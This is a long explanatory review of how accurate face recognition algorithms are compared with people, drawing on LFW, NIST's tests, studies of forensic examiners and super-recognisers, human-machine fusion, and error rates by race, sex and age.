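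This crowd put the right person first 23.9% of the time and among the first ten 91.13% of the time. FaceNet put the right person first far more often, even with a hundred times as many distractors. The workers could evidently narrow 10,000 faces to ten but could not reliably rank those ten. Fame made little difference to the first-rank score, which was 25.1% for the more popular celebrities and 22.7% for the less popular.

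Stricter thresholds also lower people's true match rates. The crowd's true match rate was 76.5% at a false match rate of 5%, but 41.6% at a false match rate of 0.2%, or one stranger in 500. Megvii's test was 200 times as strict on strangers, and its human judges worked under no such limit. The crowd saw different pictures, so its results can't be applied directly to Megvii's identity check, but they make it hard to assume that people would have passed it.

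The human figures also have weaknesses. Workers paid a tenth of a cent per pair have little reason to look closely, and the second round's results depend on which strangers happened to remain after the first. The figures measure how low-paid crowd workers performed under one particular procedure, as does the human score on LFW.

The team repeated that LFW experiment to check its methods. Ten workers again judged each of the 6,000 pairs, but this time they could answer only "same" or "not same". They scored 95.76%, about 106 fewer correct pairs than the 97.53% that Kumar and colleagues had reported for cropped faces. Miller and colleagues suspected that the gap arose because the earlier study used confidence ratings, which carry more information when averaged than yes-or-no answers do. The first version of DeepFace, which scored 97.25% in 2014, would have beaten this lower human score.

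### Forecasting accuracy at larger scale

Few testers can assemble a gallery as large as a country's population. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, proposed a way to use a smaller test to forecast how accurately people would be identified in a gallery that large.

Their model begins with records that either match exactly or do not, such as a birth date with a postcode. Call each combination a fingerprint. If three people share one fingerprint, a search can only guess among them, and each has a one-in-three chance of correct identification. For a population of n people, the expected share whom the search identifies correctly is

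κ(n) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

where p_i is the chance that a random person has fingerprint i. The bracket is the chance that at least one of the n people has it, so the sum is the expected number of different fingerprints in the population. Dividing by n gives the share. As a population grows, more newcomers share a fingerprint with someone already in it, and κ falls.

How fast accuracy falls depends on how the fingerprints are spread. Rocher and colleagues describe the spread by its entropy, which measures how well fingerprints distinguish people on average, and its tail complexity, which measures how many rare fingerprints there are. They fit both measures to scores from small tests, then use them to forecast the score on a large one. A method that is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 should be right about 21% of the time among 10,000, which is probably lower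 than a reader would expect from the first two scores.

A face is never exactly the same in two photographs, so the derivation does not strictly apply to face recognition. The team acknowledged this and relied on the fit to published results instead. For machine-learning methods, which include face recognition, the typical forecast error was 10.2 percentage points for a gallery ten times as large as the test, 18.3 points at a hundred times and 23.4 points at a thousand times. Other methods of extrapolation generally did worse.

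Face recognition is one of the identification methods that scale well, whereas identifying an author by writing style works among 100 people and then collapses. The accuracy of one version of FaceNet declines so slowly that the model, fitted to its MegaFace scores, predicts it would still identify 62% of people from one photograph among all 7.53 billion on Earth. That population is about 7,500 times larger than the million faces in the data, which takes the forecast further than any the team checked, so a margin of error of 20 points or more either way seems reasonable. Even so, the evidence contradicts the idea that FaceNet's drop in accuracy at a million faces was the start of a collapse.

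MegaFace and the scaling law both assume that the person sought is in the gallery, so neither measures false alarms for people who are not. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) notes that most academic research on identification makes this assumption, although false arrests have followed searches that ranked the wrong person first because the right person was not enrolled. As a database grows, an algorithm may keep finding the people who are in it while raising more false alarms for people who are not.

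### Poor images

The tests on LFW's own pictures show how many true matches are lost at a strict threshold. Zhang's study had a flawed human comparison, but its results on how image quality affects machines are useful. An automatic method scored the quality of each picture in IJB-A, a collection covering 500 people, from 0 to 100. Low-quality pictures, those below 30, tended to show a face turned far to the side, in the dark or partly covered. Zhang then used four networks with LFW scores of about 99% or higher to compare pictures of low and middle quality with good ones. The table gives the true match rates for one of these networks, Light CNN, which scored 99.33% on LFW.

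| False match rate | Middle-quality against good pictures | Low-quality against good pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90.5% | 56.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 80.8% | 40.2% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 67.8% | 26.9% |

Moving from middle to low image quality lowers the score by 34 to 41 points, and making the limit on false matches a hundred times stricter lowers it by 23 to 30. Either change alone would ruin an LFW-style score, and a street camera with a long watch list involves both. These networks are old now, and newer algorithms tolerate much worse pictures, but both changes still lower their scores.

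The table assumes that the operator resets the threshold for each kind of picture to keep the false match rate steady. In practice, most systems use one threshold, chosen using good photographs. Grother warned that poor pictures can cause false matches as well as missed ones. When pictures shrink to about 32 pixels across, two different people can receive a high similarity score, and the false match rate at a fixed threshold rises. Turning the head increases both kinds of error. A system with a false match rate of one in a million on portraits may therefore have a higher rate on distant faces in a crowd.

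Grother calls the range of acceptable pictures the "capture envelope". It covers pose, lighting, expression, resolution, blur, compression, closed eyes and anything that hides the face. An algorithm should work as tested on pictures within this range. He advised operators to keep all other pictures away from the neural network, which in practice means discarding them with a quality check. The check reduces false matches but increases missed ones, because the faces it discards go unrecognised.

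### The gains in NIST's tests

The decade's strongest evidence of progress comes from NIST, whose tests avoid several of LFW's weaknesses. NIST keeps its photographs hidden from developers, so they cannot repeatedly test new versions on them, and it has enough photographs to measure very low error rates. NIST (2018) tested 127 algorithms from 39 developers on a database of 26.6 million photographs. The share of searches that failed to return the right person fell from 5% in 2010 to 4% in 2014 and 0.2% in 2018.

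Most of this twentyfold gain in four years came from the same kind of neural network that had produced the parity claims on LFW. About 25 developers had algorithms that outperformed the best one from 2014. The researchers who announced a breakthrough in 2014 and 2015 were therefore right that something important had happened, even though LFW was a poor way to measure it. NIST added that the best algorithms were much more accurate than the rest, so the 0.2% figure did not describe the average product.

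Later gains were smaller because few errors remained. In February 2023 an algorithm from the French company Idemia reached 99.88% accuracy in searches of a mugshot database of 12 million people, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. ID Tech's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) lists miss rates between 0.10% and 0.15% for four developers at a false positive identification rate of 0.001, which allows one false alarm in 1,000 searches for people who are not in the database.

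By the gallery formula, keeping false alarms to one search in 1,000 with 12 million people enrolled requires a false match rate of about one in 12 billion per comparison. That is far stricter than the rate of one in 100,000 at which Megvii's system missed a third of genuine pairs. The two tests used different pictures, and some search algorithms do not follow the formula, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly, but they leave little doubt that it was very large.

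#### Beyond mugshots

A mugshot is close to the ideal picture because the police control the light and the camera, and the subject faces forward. NIST has added harder images over the years. NIST (2021) describes a "visa-border" test, which compares probes from a camera in an airport immigration lane with a gallery of portraits that nearly meet the international standard for identity photographs. The "visa-kiosk" test uses the same gallery, but its probes come from a kiosk for registered travellers. Other tests use webcam pictures and mugshots taken from the side.

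Scores on these are lower, though published figures rarely use the same threshold. ID Tech reports that SenseTime's algorithm, which missed 0.10% of people at the strict setting, succeeded 95% of the time when the face was turned far from the camera. Cognitec's algorithm ranked the right person first in 98.7% of searches with visa-like photographs. Neither figure can be compared directly with the 0.10%, because ID Tech gives no threshold for the 95%, and the 98.7% is a rank score with no limit on false alarms.

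The best algorithm for one kind of picture is often not the best for another. In the 2023 results, Idemia led on frontal mugshots, SenseTime on webcam pictures, and CloudWalk on side views, border lanes and kiosks. A single algorithm's rank can also vary widely with the kind of picture. In the one-to-one results of January 2026, an Entrust product ranked 131st on comparisons of border and kiosk pictures and 181st on border pictures with the head turned 45 degrees or more, as Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026) reports.

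By August 2026, IDEMIA Public Security led in most categories. It announced first place in every mugshot test, including the one with 12 million people, and in visa-border searches, where its errors had fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry (IDEMIA Public Security, 2026). The announcement gives no error rate or threshold for any category, so first place shows only that the other developers did worse. A 40% reduction could mean a fall from 1% to 0.6% or from 0.1% to 0.06%.

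Grother's talk in June 2026 gives a better idea of what the leading algorithms can do. He added a 2004 portrait of himself to a gallery of 12 million other people, then searched it with ten algorithms, using pictures of himself from other years. They found him, in first place and with a high score, in pictures with heavy shadow, with his head tilted by 55 degrees and with his face in full profile. They had trouble with three pictures. None of the algorithms found him in one, only one found him in another, at rank 15, and the third produced a weak match. The test covered one man and a few photographs, but it shows that an algorithm can succeed far outside the few degrees of rotation that identity photographs permit.

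Asked how accurate face recognition is, Grother said that a search will succeed "100% of the time" if the algorithm is recent and among the best, the person is in the database, the enrolled picture is not too old, nobody has manipulated the image, and the picture lies within the capture envelope. He added caveats about twins, covered faces, deliberate attacks, demographic differences and the details of the application. The remaining errors come mostly from very poor pictures, ageing over long periods, children and injuries.

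The answer is useful because it includes the conditions under which it holds. It also shows how a true statement about the leading algorithms can become false when applied to deployed systems. The operator of a watch list at a station entrance cannot choose which pictures the algorithm receives, and most passers-by are not in the database.

### The Oxford critique

In August 2025, three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute, including the lead author of the scaling study, argued that the public should not rely on such scores (Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher, 2025). *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores* acknowledges that NIST's tests are invaluable for tracking advances, but objects that companies and police forces quote figures as high as 99.95% to justify uses that the tests do not resemble. The researchers argue that the test pictures are too good, the galleries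 too small and the people in them unrepresentative of those whom cameras film.

The argument about pictures is the strongest. Rain, motion blur, sunglasses and crowds are common on a street but absent from mugshots. Canmetin and colleagues mention webcam pictures, 14% of the dataset, as NIST's attempt at realism and consider them too easy. They leave out the border, kiosk and side-view pictures, and a separate NIST test from 2024 that uses video of people who are not cooperating with the camera. NIST does test harder conditions, then, but a mugshot score doesn't measure accuracy in them, and Zhang's results show how far accuracy can fall when the type of picture changes.

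The essay is less convincing on gallery size. It points out that some services search hundreds of millions of faces, compared with NIST's 12 million, and cites the scaling study as evidence that accuracy could fall much further. But the study forecast a slow decline for faces, the opposite of what it found for writing style. False alarms would have been a better argument, since they usually grow with the gallery, and a threshold strict enough to limit them misses some genuine matches. The complaint about who appears in the test pictures is serious because error rates differ by race, sex and age.

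NIST's description of its purpose partly supports the critics. Grother states in his slides that the benchmarks measure absolute and relative performance and are neither certification nor procurement. NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* claims more for the tests, saying that they give government and law enforcement agencies information to help decide "where and how facial recognition technology can best be deployed". An agency could easily read that as an assurance that a high-ranking algorithm is ready for its cameras.

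The two sides agree about most of the facts. NIST's figures are sound for the pictures and galleries it used, and an agency can safely use them to reject a poor algorithm. They cannot show how a good one will perform with a particular camera, crowd and watch list. The Oxford essay cannot show that either, because it relies on individual police cases and one review of live trials, and does not compare the same algorithm in the laboratory and on the street. The essay calls for independent researchers to have secure access to data from real deployments, and for legal minimum standards of accuracy in high-stakes uses. The access would have to come first, since nobody can set a sensible minimum without knowing how deployed systems perform now.

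## Comparisons with trained experts, 2014 to 2026

NIST's tests rank algorithms only against one another. Comparisons with people come from much smaller experiments, and the results depend on which people take part. The parity claims of 2014 compared software with online crowd workers, but a passport office, or a court that hears evidence about a face on camera, needs to know how software compares with trained staff. But passport officers and many other professionals have done about as badly as the average person, who gets 20% to 30% of comparisons between unfamiliar faces wrong, according to *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (Towler, Dunn and colleagues, 2023).

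### Five groups of people and four algorithms

*Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018) was the first direct comparison between software and forensic facial examiners, who make slow, rigorous comparisons that can serve as evidence in court. The team tested 57 examiners, 30 facial reviewers, who make quicker comparisons to generate leads for the police, and 13 super-recognisers, who have exceptional skill with faces but no training. The control groups were 53 fingerprint examiners, who have forensic training but not in faces, and 31 undergraduates.

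The test had only 20 pairs of photographs, 12 showing the same person and eight showing different people. The examiners had said beforehand that they were willing to compare 20 pairs over three months, which let them spend as long on each pair as they would in a real case. The students did the test in one sitting. Everyone else had the full three months, and the examiners and reviewers used their own laboratories and tools. Participants rated each pair from −3 (strong support for different people) to +3 (strong support for the same person).

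Four neural networks developed between 2015 and 2017 were tested on the same pairs. None had been trained on pictures from the collection. The two newest came from the University of Maryland, and their patent application named three of the paper's authors as inventors.

| Group or algorithm | Number of people | AUC (median for people) |
|---|---|---|
| Newest 2017 algorithm | | 0.96 |
| Facial examiners | 57 | 0.93 |
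| Facial reviewers | 30 | 0.87 |
| Other 2017 algorithm | | 0.85 |
| Super-recognisers | 13 | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 53 | 0.76 |
| 2016 algorithm | | 0.76 |
| Students | 31 | 0.68 |
| 2015 algorithm | | 0.68 |

Every algorithm in the table is at "human level" for some group of humans. The 2015 algorithm matched the median student but scored far below the median examiner. The 2016 algorithm beat most students but still scored far below the examiners. Only the newest one scored above the median of every group.

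Accuracy also varied widely within groups, which the medians don't show. Each of the three groups of face specialists had at least one member who did worse than the median student, and every group except the students had at least one member who made no errors. The newest algorithm was less accurate than 35% of the examiners, 23% of the super-recognisers and 13% of the reviewers. The claim that it "matches forensic examiners" is fair for the median examiner, but a court deals with one particular examiner, who may be much better or much worse than the median.

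The groups in these comparisons are less distinct than their labels suggest. Fingerprint examiners, for instance, are a poor substitute for the untrained public. *Jack of all trades, master of one*, a 2024 study of 85 face, fingerprint and firearms examiners, found that examiners also outperform novices at visual comparisons outside their own field.

Super-recognisers are even harder to define. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) point out that researchers have no agreed definition, and criticise the 2018 study for accepting people on the basis of any one published test. Their own study used a stricter definition based on three laboratory tests, and 68 of the 270 Berlin police officers who completed all the study's tests met it. As a group, these officers outperformed their colleagues on real police material, but the laboratory tests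 often failed to identify the individuals who excelled at it. The super-recognisers' median of 0.83 in the table might have been higher with a stricter entry test, and it is the least certain of the five medians because it comes from only 13 people.

### What 20 pairs can show

AUC compares every same-person pair with every different-person pair, and with 12 pairs of one kind and 8 of the other, there are only 96 comparisons. The newest algorithm's score, 0.958 before rounding, means it got 4 of them wrong. The median examiner got about 7 wrong. A single pair of strangers that looked more alike than four of the same-person pairs would account for all of the algorithm's errors. The difference between 0.96 and 0.93 is too small to establish that the algorithm is better than the median examiner, but the gap between either score and the students' 0.68 is large enough to take seriously.

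The choice of pairs matters too. The team looked for pairs that had defeated students and algorithms from 2006, and used examiners' results from an earlier, faster test to judge difficulty. No neural network was used in the selection, which might have tilted the test in the networks' favour. However, at least one network did unusually badly on it. The 2015 network was level with students on this test, but *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same network scored 0.947 on an 84-pair test, above the median of the 73 people who had taken it with 30 seconds per pair. Of those 73 people, 27 were forensic examiners.

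AUC is also limited because it measures only the order of the ratings. Suppose an examiner gives +3 to every same-person pair and +2 to every different-person pair. The order is perfect, so the AUC is 1.0. But +2 means that the observations support a match, so in casework this examiner would wrongly link an innocent person to a crime in each of the eight different-person pairs. An algorithm with a perfect AUC can make the same errors if its threshold is badly chosen. The 2018 study set no threshold for its algorithms, so it gives no false match rate for them.

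Examiners made the most damaging human mistake, giving the highest rating (+3) to pictures of two different people, in about 4 of 456 judgments. That is a rate of 0.9%, with an upper confidence limit of 2.2%. They made the opposite error, a −3 for two pictures of the same person, 1.8% of the time. These figures are reassuring about examiners as a profession, but they rest on only eight different-person pairs. They are also a poor guide to any individual's accuracy, because an examiner who makes no false identification in eight tries could still, at the 95% confidence level, have a true error rate as high as 31%.

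### Equal scores and different errors

Towler and colleagues ran a broader comparison using the 2018 edition of a proficiency test that the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes gives practitioners every year. The test had 20 pairs of face images, 13 of which showed the same person, in conditions typical of good-quality casework. Sixteen forensic examiners took it individually, and 19 forensic laboratories submitted answers agreed on by teams of two to seven people. The researchers then gave the test to 37 super-recognisers, 106 novices and 10 open-source neural networks.

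The examiners had an average AUC of 91.0%, the super-recognisers 88.0% and the networks 87.6%, differences that could be due to chance. All three groups beat the novices, at 76.2%, and the laboratories scored highest, at 97.4%. The networks therefore matched experts who worked alone but not experts who worked in teams, as they often do in practice. The networks were freely available research models, so the result does not show what the best commercial products could have done.

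Examiners and super-recognisers had similar average scores but worked differently. Examiners spent an average of 8.7 hours on the test, while super-recognisers spent 1.1 hours. In a separate test with only two seconds per pair, super-recognisers were still highly accurate, while examiners did no better than students.

The two groups also made different mistakes. Nearly a third of the super-recognisers' errors were confident judgements that two different people were the same person. Examiners made no such errors. They called 9.1% of comparisons inconclusive, against 0.3% for super-recognisers, and tended to do so on the pairs that super-recognisers got wrong. Hahn, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers*, also found that super-recognisers' ratings clustered at the confident end of the scale, while examiners used all of it. An AUC would not help anyone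 choose between the groups. A police force looking for a face in a crowd can tolerate some false alarms and may prefer the faster super-recognisers, but the slower examiners are much safer for evidence in court.

The networks differed from both. On same-person pairs, networks and people ranked similarity in broadly the same way. On different-person pairs, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.19), so the networks tended to give higher similarity scores to the pairs that people rated less alike. There were only seven such pairs, too few to establish how networks and people differ in judging faces, but the result is consistent with the evidence that networks and people make errors on different pictures.

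### Averaging judgments

Averaging separate judgments, which researchers call fusion, should help most when the judges make different mistakes. In the 2018 study, the team rescaled each algorithm's similarity scores to the seven-point human scale, averaged the human and algorithm ratings for each pair, and calculated an AUC from the averages.

One examiner combined with the newest algorithm reached a median AUC of 1.0, which was better than two examiners combined. Adding the 2015 algorithm to an examiner brought no improvement. Averaging the ratings of four examiners or three super-recognisers also reached 1.0, without an algorithm. A median of 1.0 means that at least half of the combinations put all 96 pairings in the right order, but an examiner working with an algorithm can still make errors.

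The same experiment helps interpret the old human score on LFW, which came from averaging the answers of ten crowd workers per pair. Averaging the answers of ten students raised the median from 0.68 to 0.88. This large gain suggests that a typical single worker on LFW was noticeably less accurate than the panel, which scored 97.53%. The ten students together were still less accurate than the median examiner working alone.

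Fusion can also do harm. The 2025 paper by Phillips and colleagues found that it works best when the partners are about equally accurate. The team calls this the proximal accuracy rule and turned it into a procedure:

- if |AUC of the person − AUC of the machine| ≤ λ, average the two;
- otherwise, use the machine's answer alone.

On the 84-pair test, the best value of λ was 0.092, so adding the judgments of a person with an AUC of 0.855 could still improve the results of a machine that scored 0.947. Most people below that level made the results worse. When the team paired all 73 people with the machine, about a quarter of the combinations were less accurate than the machine alone. On the 20 pairs from 2018, the best λ was 0.188. Averaging everyone with the newest algorithm gave a mean AUC of 0.944, slightly below the algorithm's 0.958 alone, while following the rule raised the mean to 0.975.

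Those gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the team used the same set of answers to measure people's skill, choose λ and calculate the benefit. An agency would have to test its staff first and then apply the rule to new cases, and the best λ evidently differs from one test to another.

Fusion also requires the person and the machine to judge separately and a computer to combine their results. In most workplaces the person sees the machine's answer and then decides, so the 1.0 from 2018 is no guide to how well an examiner will do there. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, tested this arrangement with 160 people and a simulated system that was right 95% of the time. Most people did better with its help than without it, but their average stayed below 95%. A few reached 100%, so results again depended heavily on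 the individual. In an earlier experiment that the paper reanalyses, people improved from 75.8% to 85.0% with advice that was 97.6% accurate. They would have done far better to accept all of it, but they overruled some correct answers and accepted some wrong ones. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, published later in 2024, describes the same pattern in the few other studies of such teams.

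### Identical twins and face masks

People were long better than algorithms at telling identical twins apart. In a 2011 experiment, people with enough time distinguished pictures of identical twins from two pictures of one person with about 93% accuracy, and the best commercial algorithm did worse. *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change* (Parde, Strehle and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison with a neural network and 87 students. The test had 40 pairs of pictures of the same person, 40 of identical twins and 40 of unrelated people of the same sex, race and approximate age. Each student saw one of three versions, in which the second picture showed the face from the front, turned by 45 degrees or in full profile.

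The students' mean AUC for twins was 0.874 with two frontal pictures, but fell to 0.691 at 45 degrees and 0.652 in profile. The paper gives the network's AUC for twins as 0.96, and the network equalled or beat every student in five of the six combinations of angle and pair type. This is a real reversal, with two qualifications. The researchers cropped the pictures to the inner face, the only region the network uses, which removed hair that people might have relied on. They also tested no examiners or super-recognisers, whom they expected to do better than students.

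In a NIST test from the same period, no algorithm could reject identical twins when its threshold was set to accept one in 10,000 pairs of strangers. This appears to contradict the previous result, but both can be true. Suppose a network gives two pictures of one woman a score of 0.85, and a picture of her with one of her twin 0.80, while a threshold of 0.50 is enough to reject nearly all strangers. The network has ranked the two pairs correctly, but the system would still accept the twin. Parde and colleagues accept that the findings are compatible and conclude that claims about these networks have to be interpreted in light of the problem they address.

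*Face masks and fake masks* (Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues, 2024) tested four algorithms at the thresholds their developers recommended, using photographs that volunteers had supplied of themselves. On unmasked faces, two research algorithms, from Imperial College London and the University of Surrey, made no mistakes. The 311 people who judged the same photographs, 136 of them super-recognisers selected by three demanding tests, averaged 89%. The two older algorithms produced too many false matches. One was a public version of FaceNet, the design that had scored 99.63% on LFW.

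Real face masks lowered the human average to 81% and made all four algorithms less accurate. They reduced accuracy more than masks the researchers had added by computer, which are the kind NIST uses in its own mask tests. The algorithms rejected more genuine pairs, since a mask on one face makes two pictures look less alike. Because masks hindered both people and algorithms, neither could simply take over from the other.

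### Where machines are ahead

On sharp, roughly frontal photographs of unrelated adults, the best algorithms are now much more accurate than untrained people and very probably more accurate than most examiners working alone. Only about a third of examiners beat the best algorithm in the 2018 study, and algorithms have improved much since. *Super-recognizers sample visual information of superior computational value for facial recognition*, a 2025 paper, describes neural networks as at least equal to the best human performers.

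Nobody can directly test the claim of human parity at strict thresholds. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern algorithms miss fewer than 1% of genuine pairs at a false match rate below one in a million on images like those that governments use. Showing that a person makes false matches as rarely would take 3 million error-free comparisons, or more than 600 years of full-time work at the 26 minutes a pair that examiners took in the European test.

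The evidence does not cover teams or authentic police images. Forensic laboratories were well ahead of the open-source networks in 2018, but none of these studies has compared laboratories with current commercial algorithms. Ramon and Vowels write that how super-recognisers compare with the technology "remains unanswered". That is true for police images, but Ritchie and colleagues, among others, have made the comparison with clear photographs.

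People can catch some of an algorithm's errors even when it is far more accurate than they are overall. Edakoth and colleagues showed 801 untrained volunteers pairs of strangers that four commercial algorithms had wrongly matched. The volunteers rejected more than 90% of the false matches that occur at loose thresholds and about 80% of those that remain at the strictest ones, which are fewer but involve people who look more alike. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes a similar effect in database searches, where better algorithms return more confusable candidates and make the examiner's choice harder.

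As with Megvii's failed cases, the 80% does not show that people are better than the algorithms, and the researchers say they were not trying to rank the two. The volunteers also failed to recognise a third of the genuine pairs, counting "unsure" answers as failures. These were among the harder genuine pairs, but a reviewer who performed this way at a checkpoint would turn away many honest travellers for each impostor caught.

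Experts also struggle with poor images, where their help would be most useful. In an experiment by Norell and colleagues, forensic experts compared studio portraits with surveillance pictures. They were 94% to 99% accurate on the best pictures and 45% to 54% accurate on the worst, according to *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025). Merino and colleagues tested untrained people on mugshots reduced to different sizes. When the pupils were 10 pixels apart, compared with about 100 in the originals, people were right 50.7% of the time, no better than chance. At 5 pixels they were right 35.9% of the time, but their average confidence was still 70.7%.

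## Error rates by race, sex and age, 2018 to 2026

Most of the scores compared so far, for people and for machines, are averages over everyone in the test. An average can look excellent while a system fails a small group badly. Suppose 95% of a system's users belong to group A, for whom it is wrong 0.5% of the time, and 5% belong to group B, for whom it is wrong 10% of the time. The overall error rate is

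0.95 × 0.5% + 0.05 × 10% = 0.975%

so the owner can advertise an accuracy of 99%, although the system is wrong about members of group B one time in ten.

A system can have a low overall error rate and a much higher one for a particular group. If the overall error rate is e and a group makes up a share w of the test, the group's error rate can be as high as e/w if every error falls on that group. For example, if 300 of LFW's 6,000 pairs showed people from one group, all 30 of Megvii's errors could have been among them, giving that group an error rate of 10%. Only separate scores for each group can rule this out, and LFW is too small to provide them.

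NIST calls a difference in error rates between groups a demographic differential. It considers this more precise than "bias", which has several other meanings.

### Gender Shades

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), the best-known study of the problem, examined three commercial programs, from Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, that guess whether the person in a photograph is a man or a woman. It did not test face recognition. The existing test collections were of little use for comparing skin types because people with lighter skin made up most of them, including 79.6% of IJB-A, which Zhang later used to study image quality, and 86.2% of Adience.

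*Gender Shades* introduced a test set of 1,270 people, the Pilot Parliaments Benchmark, balanced by sex and skin type. Buolamwini and Gebru classified skin on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use, and scored each combination of sex and skin type separately. The highest error rate was 34.7%, for darker-skinned women, while the figure for lighter-skinned men was 0.8%. Scores by sex or skin type alone would have hidden part of this gap, because they would have averaged darker-skinned women with people whom the programs classified more accurately.

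IBM and Microsoft responded in 2018 by announcing improved versions. A 2019 follow-up audit by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini found that all three companies tested in the first study had released new versions, with error rates for darker-skinned women 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points lower. This quick improvement shows that much of the original gap came from how the companies had built their products. Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not tested, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for the same group. Amazon objected that guessing a person's sex is a different task from recognising who the person is.

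NIST's researchers also distinguished guessing a person's sex from recognizing a face. A program that guesses sex sorts a single picture into one of two categories, whereas face recognition compares the vectors of two pictures. A system could mistake a woman for a man in every photograph and still match her photographs to one another perfectly. The 34.7% is therefore an error rate for guessing sex, not for identifying people, though many people have cited it as evidence about face recognition.

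### NIST's study of 189 algorithms

Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, measured the equivalent effects in face recognition itself. They ran 189 mostly commercial algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs were US mugshots, pictures from applications for visas and immigration benefits, and pictures of travellers at the border. Only the mugshots had race recorded. For the rest, they used country of birth as a stand-in for race, choosing 24 countries with little long-distance immigration.

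False match rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. The rates on good-quality application photographs were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for people from Eastern Europe. The rates on US mugshots were highest for American Indians and also raised for Black and Asian people. Women had two to five times as many false matches as men, and children and old people had more than middle-aged adults.

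False non-match rates usually differed between groups by a factor of less than three, and the pattern was different from that of false matches. On mugshots, Black people had the lowest rate of missed matches and Asian and American Indian people the highest. On border photographs, which are of lower quality, the algorithms generally missed people born in Africa and the Caribbean more often. On mugshots, the algorithms tended to confuse two different Black people more often than two different white people, but they were slightly better at matching two photographs of the same Black person, so "less accurate on Black faces" is too simple a description.

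Several algorithms from Chinese developers were exceptions, with low false match rates for East Asian faces that were sometimes lower than for white faces. In database searches, some algorithms, including one from Idemia and one from the Japanese company NEC, also showed no detectable difference in false positives between groups. The NEC algorithm was, on many measures, the most accurate NIST had tested. An algorithm can therefore be highly accurate without a large difference between groups.

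This last finding is narrower than the rest of the study because the search tests used only mugshots of Black and white Americans aged 20 to 40. They left out the East Asian and elderly people who had some of the highest false match rates elsewhere.

### One threshold for different groups

Grother and colleagues did not try to establish what caused the differences, but part of the mechanism is clear. A system normally applies one threshold to everyone because, as NIST points out, it usually cannot adjust to the person in the picture. If one group's scores are generally higher than another's, the same threshold will produce different error rates.

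A small shift in scores can produce a large difference in false match rates. Suppose the scores for pairs of strangers in group A follow a bell curve, and the system's owner sets the threshold so that one such pair in 100,000 exceeds it. If group B's curve has the same shape but lies one standard deviation higher, about one pair of strangers in 1,800 will exceed the threshold, roughly 55 times group A's rate. If the scores for genuine pairs are also higher in group B, the system will miss fewer of them. NIST found this pattern of more false matches and fewer misses for Black people in mugshots.

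A stricter threshold lowers both groups' error rates but increases the ratio between them. If the owner loosens the threshold until one in 100 pairs of strangers from group A exceeds it, about one in 11 pairs from group B will too, only nine times group A's rate. Grother and colleagues criticise most academic studies for comparing groups at equal false match rates, which in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides the difference a real system would produce.

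The most common explanation for the differences in scores is training data. A network trained on images of few people from a group has had little chance to learn what distinguishes them from one another. *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a 2026 report from the Federation of American Scientists, cites a 2011 study in which Western algorithms did better on white faces and East Asian algorithms did better on East Asian faces. The 2019 results for Chinese algorithms fit the same explanation.

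Equal numbers of images from each group don't guarantee balanced training data, and a network trained on them can still learn different things about different groups. BUPT-Balancedface, for example, has equal numbers of images of white, Indian, Asian and African people. According to FAS, researchers later noticed that the Asian and Indian faces consistently took up more of the picture.

Photography mainly affects missed matches. NIST mentions cameras that underexpose dark skin, cameras that overexpose fair skin, and cameras that aren't adjusted for very tall or short people, who then appear at an angle. NIST's two results for missed matches are consistent with this. Police take mugshots with lighting designed to suit all skin tones, and Black people had the fewest missed matches in those photographs. But the border photographs showed different people, and Grother and colleagues warned that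 the mugshot result might come from differences in the number of years between photographs.

### The other-race effect in people

People's accuracy also varies with whose faces they see. They are generally better at recognising faces of their own race than those of other races, which psychologists call the other-race effect. A common explanation is that people learn to tell apart the kinds of faces they see most often, much as a network does with its training pictures. Grother and colleagues cite evidence that human performance varies by sex and race, and in particular with the combination of the reviewer's group and the photographed person's group.

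A human baseline depends on who judged whose faces. The Texas students in the 2007 study saw only white faces, so their score does not show whether the algorithms would have beaten them on Black or East Asian faces. The human scores on LFW are averages over all the faces in it. If a panel of white reviewers gets 95% of white pairs and 90% of Black pairs right, an algorithm that gets 93% of both right is below "human level" for white faces and above it for Black faces. With a panel of Black reviewers, the result could be reversed.

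The effect also matters when people check a system's results. Grother and colleagues explain that police searches without a threshold always return a list of candidates, so differences in the algorithm's false positive rate do not matter and the outcome depends on the reviewer. A police force that relies on its staff to correct for an algorithm's differences between groups would need to know how accurate those staff are on each group.

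### NIST's figures in 2025

NIST still publishes error rates by group, and FAS analysed its table from March 2025. By then the leading algorithms were far more accurate overall than those of 2019, but the top algorithm's false match rate ranged from about one in 15,000 for East European men aged 35 to 50 to about one in 50 for West African women over 65. FAS gives the ratio as 358.

That ratio compares the best and worst of many small groups, so chance makes it larger. Averages over broader groups are more reliable. Among the ten best algorithms, the false match rate was about 23 times as high for West Africans as for East Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35.

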